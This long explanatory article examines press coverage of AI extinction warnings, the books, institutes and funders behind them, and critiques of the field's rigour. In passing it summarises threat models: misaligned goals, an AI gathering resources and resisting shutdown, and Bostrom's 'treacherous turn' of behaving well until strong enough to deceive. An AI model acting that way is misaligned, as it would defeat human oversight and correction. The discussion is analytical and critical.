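# Mainstream journalism on AI existential risk and the criticisms of its credibility

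## What the extinction warning says and how a news story is built from it

Since about 2014, newspapers and magazines have reported a warning that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but permanently unable to control its own future. Researchers call the chance of either outcome an existential risk. Some of the people giving this warning helped found the field, and some run the companies that sell the technology. Other scientists think the danger is close to zero. A second dispute is about whether reporters have examined the warning or merely repeated it, and whether readers can trust their coverage.

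An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill everyone or nearly everyone. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the best-known example, a single sentence urging the world to give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as well as to dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people who disagree about all three could sign it.

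### The warning in its simplest form

The usual argument behind the sentence is that AI may come to outperform the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, a level researchers call superintelligence, and that it may have goals its makers did not intend. In that case, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off, because it would be better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking.

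Newcomers often struggle with the warning's claims about AI goals. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes a small experiment that shows the problem. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Researchers call such a gap between intended and actual behaviour misalignment. It is harmless with a coin, but the warning is about the same kind of error in a far more capable system with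 access to, say, a power grid.

The extinction warning doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or hating anybody. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, by a system's outputs and their effects, and they leave open whether it experiences anything. A story about software "waking up" is therefore about a different claim. The technology writer Karl Bode complained of this confusion in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (September 2026), where he accused the press of weeks of false reports that AI had become as aware as a human being and was about to wipe out humanity.

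According to Bengio and colleagues, the disaster can happen only if a system is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been put somewhere that gives it the chance. Some sceptics argue that AI will never acquire the ability, while others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The phrase "loss of control", which appears constantly in this coverage, has a narrower and a wider sense. Bengio and colleagues use it mainly for AI systems that actively escape oversight, with no clear way to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively cede control. In those cases, humanity could lose its say over the future without any system disobeying or anyone dying, so a reporter who treats "loss of control" and "extinction" as synonyms changes the claim.

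### Other dangers that go by the name of "AI risk"

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means a person intends the harm and uses AI to carry it out, as in scams, cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts. Systemic risks come from wide adoption, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's own judgement as they rely on AI. The 2025 edition of their report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition left out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Systems far weaker than today's best can make biased decisions or be used for surveillance, both common subjects of AI news.

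The categories overlap, because an engineered pandemic could kill on an enormous scale, so misuse could conceivably cause extinction too. But the evidence differs, and so do the remedies, since keeping pathogen instructions from a criminal is a different task from making a system's goals match its maker's.

News stories often mix all this together. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could outrun human control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) carried a photograph whose caption was about a different remark, that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. Someone skimming the page could easily take the attack as a sign that AI had begun to escape human control.

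### From a claim to a story

The Burnham story is a useful example because it can be followed almost by the minute. It began on 29 November, when the two heads of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), published on the small technology site Paktechstan, quoted the letter. Burnham addressed the committee the next day, and at 3:14 pm the government published a press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) time-stamped its own story 3:11 pm, so its journalists had presumably worked from the hearing or an advance text.

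At this stage a reporter chooses whom to quote and which point goes first, and somebody writes a headline. CNA ran the headline The Straits Times would later use, except that one had "UK's" and the other "Britain's". The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 ran a Reuters story under exactly the same headline as CNA (2026). ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), also a wire story, led with a different phrase from the same event. The Straits Times shortened its title for the browser tab by cutting the call for global action, which left only the warning. By 2 December, in Faisal's headline, AI was already outpacing oversight. "Could" had become "is" in two days, although Faisal wrote more carefully in the text that oversight "may already be losing the race".

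That mismatch between headline and text is common, and the reporter is often not to blame. In the print tradition, according to an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, editors write the headlines and reporters rarely see them beforehand. But Castillo (2025), in *The anatomy of an NPR headline*, found that reporters at the American public broadcaster NPR draft a headline and settle it with their editor. Castillo also points out that a headline usually carries one idea while the article carries several. When the subject is as hedged as this one, the hedges are the first part left out of the headline.

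News coverage reworked the 2023 statement in the same way. The Center for AI Safety headed its release "Top AI Scientists Warn". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) called the signatories executives, Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* called them industry leaders, and The Guardian's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023) called them experts. Each label fits some of the people who signed, but a reader will probably weigh a warning from scientists differently from one by executives with a product to sell, so the choice of label shapes their judgment before they reach the first paragraph. Engadget's "on par with nuclear war" also goes further than the statement, which says AI should be on the same list of priorities but does not compare the size of the dangers. That exaggeration began with the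 Center for AI Safety, whose own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Other outlets then repeat the story. The classic measurement of this is Pew Research Center's *How News Happens*, which followed the news in Baltimore for one week in July 2009. Across six major storylines, 83% of the stories added no new information. Government officials had initiated 63% of the stories and the press 14%, and first accounts often repeated official press releases word for word, frequently without labeling them. One storyline concerned a plan to put listening devices on city buses. The transit authority dropped the plan within hours of a newspaper reporter taking it up, yet 10 of the 14 local stories still presented it as a possibility afterward. Data from one American city in 2009 can't give a rate for AI news in 2026, but the study does explain why a hundred headlines may rest on one piece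 of reporting.

### Reports, features, opinion and reviews

A news report states what happened and who made which claim. Readers can expect accurate facts, clear attribution and some effort to reach people who disagree. A report of Burnham's speech can meet that standard even if Burnham is wrong about AI, which is much of what critics dislike about such reports.

A magazine feature takes longer, usually follows a few people closely, and may reach its own judgement. Readers can fairly ask what the writer checked and whom the writer left out. An opinion article argues a case. The science writer Philip Ball, who attacks the warning in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), has to give readers true facts but not equal space for the other side. A book reviewer has to set out the author's argument fairly before judging it, but need not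 contact the author's opponents.

The publication a piece appears in is a poor guide to what kind of piece it is, since magazines print opinion and newspapers print long features. Critics of the coverage frequently ignore the differences between kinds. For example, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, objects to journalists giving a platform to people in what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, an acronym for seven linked ideologies that, in Torres's account, helped to launch the race to build superintelligence. Torres's examples link to a New York Times opinion podcast, an article in that paper's magazine, a Forbes Australia explainer and a YouTube video. Different standards apply to an interviewer on an opinion podcast and a news reporter, though both may have failed to meet them.

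### Frame, sourcing, standing and hype

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition of a frame in media research. To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or praise, and what to do. Not every frame does all four. Burnham's press office led with a remedy, that humans must stay in control, while Reuters led with the problem. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), an explainer for The Week, framed the issue as a question about a politician's power.

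Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described the same option as letting 400 die. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its readers. He also warns that reporters can obey every rule of objectivity, scatter a few opposing facts through a story, and still leave its main frame unchallenged. One sceptical sentence in the twelfth paragraph, for example, does little to counter a headline about extinction.

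Sourcing means the people and documents a story relies on and how openly the writer identifies them. In the Baltimore study, nearly all the reporting on a local swine flu vaccine trial came from the university's own news release and press conference, which is thin sourcing even if all of it was accurate.

Standing is a narrower concept, which means having a voice in the news as a source whose interpretation the journalist quotes. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2009), in *Standing*, borrowed the term from law, where it means the right to bring a challenge before a court. A group can receive heavy coverage without having standing. The institute's two directors have standing in Faisal's article, while the ministry in the Straits Times caption appears only as the target of an attack. Ferree and colleagues observe that most journalists would defend their choices by pointing to a source's power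 to affect what happens. The head of a large AI company nearly always meets that test, but an academic critic may not.

Hype is the hardest of these words to define. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it broadly, as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Intemann's *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022) restricts it to exaggeration of the positive aspects of science. A prediction of doom could be hype under the broad definition, but hardly under Intemann's unless it also makes the product look good by implying immense power. The broad definition is more useful for judging news, provided that it covers frightening claims as well as rosy ones. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adds that exaggerated news articles help to create hype as well as transmit it. Engadget's report of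 the 2023 statement exaggerates slightly when it opens by describing the signatories as "effectively confirming" earlier fears, since a signature confirms only that the signatory is worried.

### Why reporters find the subject hard

Most reporting on harm starts from something that has happened. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many of the sources for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, are newspaper articles. Such a catalogue cannot include extinction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A reporter can check whether a laboratory result is real, but how far it applies to a more powerful system is debatable, and the reporter cannot settle that before publication.

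The people who know most about AI often work for the companies that develop it. They have seen unreleased models, and they have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That may be true of their forecasts, but reporters still need insiders because some facts have no other source. For example, Faisal's article reports OpenAI's own valuation of its AI research agents' work in September 2026, which only OpenAI could produce. The figure was about twice what the company paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Bengio and colleagues note that developers also have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

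Experts disagree about the risk to a degree that is rare in science reporting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The same survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. Reading the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. A reporter who quotes one person from each camp is balanced but tells the reader almost nothing about who is more likely to be right. This may be why Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

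Critics object to the coverage for different reasons. Bode accuses the press of repeating the industry's doomsday talk, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, holds that the industry imposed the story. Torres faults reporters for not knowing the worldview of the people they quote. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the coverage draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Other critics complain that it frightens people needlessly, or that it plays down a real danger.

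## The books, institutes and research papers behind the warnings

Philosophers and computer scientists developed the extinction warning in books and papers before most reporters had heard of it, and reporters still use their arguments and examples. Five books did most to bring those arguments to the public. Most of the books' authors worked at, or helped found, a small group of non-profit institutes that have received much of their money from the same few donors.

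### Five books, from 2014 to 2025

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. Four years later he began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew beyond what he had planned, as Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, recounts in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller.

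Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have almost any aim, including a pointless one. Whatever the aim, the machine would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve that aim. It might also improve its own design and overtake people too quickly for them to react. In the best-known illustration, a machine built to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips, without any malice. Bostrom also thinks good behaviour in a laboratory may be poor evidence of safety, because a weak system may behave well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. He calls this change the "treacherous turn".

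*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, surveys possible futures. Tegmark calls bacteria Life 1.0 because they change only by evolving, and humans Life 2.0 because they can also learn, which he likens to rewriting their software. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. He describes about a dozen outcomes, including an AI that quietly protects people, one that keeps them like animals in a zoo and one that wipes them out. He asks readers which outcome they would prefer, rather than predicting which will happen.

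Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) carried a different kind of authority because Russell co-wrote the textbook from which many AI researchers learned the subject. Russell criticises the field's usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, because people are bad at stating everything they want and a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever they leave out. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are. A machine certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, whereas an uncertain one can treat a person's reaching for the switch as a sign that it is doing something wrong, and let it happen. Of the five books, this one offers the most specific engineering remedy, which reporters tend to omit when they cite Russell only as a worried expert.

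Toby Ord, another philosopher at FHI, covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord considers AI the largest single risk and estimates about a one-in-ten chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. That estimate includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent tyranny. Sandberg calls the book the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, although the astronomer Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Few books of the kind have reached as wide an audience as Ord's, and Sandberg notes that a British prime minister quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations.

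The most extreme of the five is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They argue that nobody can choose what a trained AI ends up wanting, that its wants would almost certainly leave no room for people, and that people would lose any fight with it. They go further than Bostrom and Ord, who wrote about a serious possibility, and say that if any group on Earth builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. In a passage reprinted by MIRI (2025), they insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. The claim is still conditional, and they propose an international agreement to stop anyone from building a superintelligence this way.

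Only *Superintelligence* came from an academic publisher, Oxford University Press. Trade houses published the other four books. Knopf published Tegmark's, Viking published Russell's, and Bloomsbury published Ord's. Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares's, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An academic press normally sends a manuscript to outside scholars before accepting it, while a trade house mostly considers whether the book will sell. Four of the five books therefore didn't have to satisfy a referee before publication, though this doesn't make Russell less of an expert than Bostrom.

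### What the reviewers made of the 2025 book

Newspapers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it for The New York Times, likened it to a Scientology manual, and the experience of reading it to being shut in with annoying students on their first mushroom trip, according to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Grace Byron also criticized it in The Washington Post. In the passage excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), she grants that the authors are experts but finds their instructions vague, their arguments belabored and their fables too many, and says the book sounds like the complaint of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

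The Guardian made it Book of the Day. Its nonfiction books editor, David Shariatmadari, called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. The New Yorker listed it among the year's best books so far.

Marche's comparisons and much of Byron's complaint are about how tiresome the book is to read, which doesn't show that it is wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) raised a more substantial objection, that earlier predictions of disaster have failed. Its examples include Malthus on population, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer observed that somebody can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right. A bad record is a reason to give Yudkowsky's confidence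 less weight, but critics still have to answer his argument separately.

Specialist outlets focused more on that argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opened by saying that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kraus concluded that the case depends on three unsettled questions. In *More Was Possible*, Collier, who had read a great deal of the authors' earlier writing, judged the book more accessible but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite work and premises that the authors never fully explain. The newsletter Transformer's *Book Review* considered the warning important but the book a chore to read.

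The bluntness that annoyed some reviewers was deliberate. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a disagreement over tactics among people who fear AI. One camp thinks moderate language preserves access to government, industry and universities. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to a case made without hedging.

MIRI's accounts confirm that the book was part of a campaign. The institute says it wrote the book to raise an alarm and never expected to profit. Its audited *Financial Statements* record $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025. Advertising cost $350,309 that year, up from $250 the year before. None of this is improper, and many charities publish books. But an editor who commissions a review or books the authors for an interview is also helping a non-profit with its main project of the year, and could tell readers so in half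 a sentence.

### The institutes and their donors

MIRI is the oldest of the five institutes. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky started out trying to build artificial general intelligence before deciding that it might be deadly. From the institute's founding in 2000 until about 2022, its staff mostly did technical research on making such systems safe, but then they lost hope in that work. Kraus quotes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve the problem. MIRI later shifted its spending toward outreach, which rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.8 million in 2025, while research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. It has since launched AI StopWatch, its own channel for AI news and analysis, so it now competes with the reporters who use it as a source.

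MIRI's donors include some of the richest people in technology. Its *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the charitable funder Open Philanthropy first, with $15.9 million over the institute's lifetime. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is second with $5.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, is listed with $3.4 million, and Tallinn is listed separately with $1.6 million. These totals include matching money that the gifts attracted. MIRI still has little money compared with the companies it criticises. In its end-of-2025 appeal, it sought $6 million and raised about $1.8 million from donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds.

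Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had unusual freedom for a university research group. James Martin provided its first money, and the school he endowed at Oxford for such projects supplied 60% of its funds up to 2016. A reinsurance company and private donors supplied the rest in equal parts. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, much of which FHI never spent. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and Sandberg gives the same account at length. Sandberg admits he is not unbiased, and the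 faculty might describe those years differently.

In 2006 FHI launched a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk still takes place. FHI also helped to start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding director in 2012. Rees, Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the centre, which also studies pandemics, climate change and other dangers. Its AI work is small, with the equivalent of three full-time staff according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of the field's workforce.

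Tegmark and Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. According to the institute's *Finances*, an early gift from Elon Musk paid for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the programme's first round. In 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency that Longterm Wiki, an online database, values at $665.8 million. That is an enormous sum for an institute that spent $17.4 million in 2024 and had 29 employees in 2025. Most newspaper readers who have heard of the institute will know it for the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

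The Center for AI Safety was about a year old when its one-sentence statement on extinction drew worldwide attention in May 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the center over 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $9.2 million of that. Open Philanthropy advised the foundation, and its own list of grants to the center includes $4.0 million for general support in 2023. The center received another $1.9 million that October as an "exit grant" intended to cover about a year of running costs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

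Moskovitz and Tuna's money has therefore helped to fund MIRI, FHI and the Center for AI Safety, Tallinn's has helped to fund MIRI and the Cambridge centre, and Buterin's has helped to fund MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. A reporter who quotes three of these institutes is quoting connected sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks in print. Shared donors don't show that anyone changed their views for money, since donors usually look for people who already agree with them.

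### How large the field has become

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, gives the best recent headcount. It estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar matters. For each organisation, the author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess.

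The post's staff numbers are loose guesses. It lists 10 staff at the Future of Life Institute, while Longterm Wiki lists 29. It counts five people in MIRI's advocacy work, while MIRI reports about seven in communications alone, plus a governance team. One commenter noticed that earlier estimates had always been revised upwards and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100%. The list is also broader than the phrase "AI safety movement" implies. It includes 50 people at the European Union's AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which is better known for criticising the power of technology companies than for warning of extinction. So 1,100 is a fair indication of size, but not a count of the people who expect AI to kill everybody.

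Research papers have grown in number faster than staff. AI safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. A language model classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 of them as safety research. The boundary between safety and related topics, such as reliability, is unclear, and the count excludes the reports, preprints and blog posts in which a lot of safety work appears.

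Total spending on AI safety in 2017 was roughly $9 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts 2025 giving by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $409 million in 232 grants. Manifund itself makes grants in the field. The next largest funder on its list, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Coefficient expects to allocate $1 billion in 2026, but for catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but is forecast to be the second-largest funder in 2026, with $250 million. If that happens, the wealth of one of the field's biggest donors will depend on the success of an AI company. Some of these funders also pay for reporting on AI.

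Manifund compiled the bulletin from public information and warns that its numbers are often best guesses, and that it may count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund also runs a database of grants. *Announcing Trace*, which introduced the database, reports a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, across more than 4,500 grants. The total draws on tax filings and funders' own lists. Where funders publish nothing, Manifund uses estimates, citing an essay that defends made-up statistics. A reporter can safely write that the money has grown very quickly and that one funder dominates, but would need to describe any exact total as estimated.

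### A review of 81 academic papers

The field has grown, but it has not necessarily become more rigorous. The most direct examination of its academic writing is by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers who study how societies assess new technologies. They examined what scholars take for granted when writing about AI escaping human control, and considered only peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be the most careful.

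In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They removed 45 duplicates from the 233 results, read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 articles. They then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria on a full reading. At least two of the three read each article, using a common coding sheet.

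Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define AI by comparison with humans, as a rival that keeps winning at games and tests. A considerable proportion also assume that machines will become conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how. The papers very often calculate dates and probabilities. One philosopher, Leonard Dung, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while two others suggest that building AI agents out of language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make an author look like an expert without making the future any more knowable. The papers describe AI as if it becomes more capable by itself, and almost none discuss what its development needs to continue, including chips, data centres, investment and political consent.

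A few papers are exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that hardware limits and declining research productivity stand in the way of runaway growth in machine intelligence, which is at least a claim that events can test. At the other extreme, two authors propose humanoid robots as heirs to pass on the best of the human species, so peer review evidently did not filter out speculation. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to priorities for policymakers.

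The criticism about missing material conditions is the review's strongest. Journalists can use it by asking anyone who forecasts catastrophe where the chips and electricity will come from. The criticism about consciousness fits some of the 81 papers but not the books that reporters mostly rely on, because Bostrom's paperclip example doesn't depend on the machine having feelings and Russell's argument is about objectives.

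The review acknowledges that the two databases it searched don't contain every scholarly view and that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. It reports its findings in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", without counts, so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 60 of the papers assume machine consciousness. It included only articles in English whose main subject is existential risk. That criterion would probably exclude an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, however relevant, and most of the conference papers classed as safety research. The search also covers nothing published since September 2024.

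The sample includes both believers and sceptics like Thorstad, so it does not represent the AI safety movement. In discussing politics, Bareis and colleagues also group together people who disagree. They list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped move the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

### Peer review, shared sources and testable claims

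Critics of the field most often complain that too little of its work goes through peer review. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the literature in which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent believer in AI catastrophe, found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Researchers inside the field have said much the same. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, itself a LessWrong post, says that most work on alternative accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe has neither the detail of a book nor the rigour of a peer-reviewed paper. Informal publication is quick and lets anyone object in the comments, which is how the author of the 2025 headcount learned that one organisation had been entered twice. But commenters are self-selected and mostly share the author's interests, whereas a journal's referees may not share the field's assumptions.

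Critics also complain that the same people cite one another. There is a fair amount of evidence for this, though most of it is circumstantial. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* traces the original scenarios to two people, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and the forum where his followers gathered grew out of FHI's blog. Bareis and colleagues found that Bostrom was a key point of reference in the papers they studied, and that several of the papers took their timetable from the same survey of experts. Among commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* collected responses to the 2025 book for a large readership, appears on MIRI's list of past donors with $25,010. Any young speciality is likely to look like this, because few people have written about its subject, but reporters risk mistaking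 repetition of an idea for confirmation of it.

The most serious complaint is that nothing could prove the warning wrong. Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Dated predictions are an exception, and Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology failed. The general argument is much harder to disprove. Yudkowsky has also argued that clear signs of human-level AI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives, and the treacherous turn implies that a dangerous system might pass every test. Together, these claims make the theory consistent with any amount of reassuring evidence. The theory could still be true, but a reporter should ask what observation would change a forecaster's mind, and be cautious if the answer is "nothing".

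Defenders reply that the field has changed. Sandberg recalls AI practitioners doubting that there was any real science to AI safety, which is partly why FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences. Those conferences now publish hundreds of safety papers each year, which must pass the same peer review as any other work. Few of their authors come from the original circle. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Some of the field's most honoured scientists, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now also give the warning themselves. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge this, and find it troubling that people with such achievements make some of the strongest claims.

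The reply is a good answer to the charge that AI safety is not a science, but it is weaker support for the prediction of extinction, because most of the new papers are about something narrower. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, 457 are on training models to behave as intended, and only 34 are on scheming and deception. Hinton and Bengio won their prizes for making neural networks work. That qualifies them to say what such systems can do, but it gives them no special skill at forecasting what will happen to a civilisation. Experiments can show whether today's models hide goals that nobody intended, but the forecast of extinction goes well beyond those results.

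## How newspapers and magazines have presented the danger since 2014

On 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the British newspaper The Independent published a warning about AI by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is the earliest of several landmark articles whose headlines, pictures and sources show how coverage of the danger has changed.

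### Hawking and Bostrom, 2014 and 2015

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) begin *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* with a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. They write that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction is tempting but could be "our worst mistake in history". They then discuss autonomous weapons, economic upheaval, and machines that keep improving their own design until nobody can control them. The four write that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly tell them to call when they got here, yet that is more or less how it is treating AI.

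The Independent began the headline with Hawking's name and ran his photograph, although Russell was the only one of the four authors who worked in AI. The article quotes nobody who disagrees, which is normal for an opinion piece. It also says that little serious research on the problem is done outside four non-profit institutes, one of which, the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark had just helped to found. The author note describes him as a physics professor at MIT and doesn't mention his role in the institute.

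Four days later, the website Neatorama retold the article as a story about Hawking's fear. Alex (2014), in *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, called it "his op-ed", although he was one of four scientists who wrote it and the word "terrified" does not appear in the original. The four had also written a version for the Huffington Post, with the same comparison to aliens. HackerNoon gives its headline as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", which mentions neither Hawking nor Depp. That December, an interviewer asked Hawking about the new system he used to speak, and he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC reported his answer under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* and added that others were "less gloomy".

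The New Yorker gave the subject far more room in November 2015, when it published *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of Bostrom. Under the title, the magazine asked whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Khatchadourian went to Oxford and watched Bostrom blend vegetables into the "elixir" that he drank for lunch. He also reported that Bostrom avoids handshakes, has 14 lamps in his office and wears an ankle band with the contact details of a company that will freeze his body when he dies.

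Khatchadourian's profile of Nick Bostrom also gives early space to people who think he is wrong. Khatchadourian remarks that those who see no problem with AI tend to be the ones who work on it. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, calls the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft says the argument is really about religion. Khatchadourian contrasts these views with the speed of recent progress. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe what is in a picture, and a month later Google announced a system that could write captions for photographs. The profile leaves the reader thinking that the danger is speculative, that the experts have been wrong about timing before, and that some forethought would do no harm.

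Khatchadourian is less careful in his coverage of money. He reports that Bostrom's institute was helping to evaluate applications for $10 million in research grants from Elon Musk. Much later in the article, he mentions that the institute was about to receive $1.5 million from Musk, but he doesn't connect the two facts.

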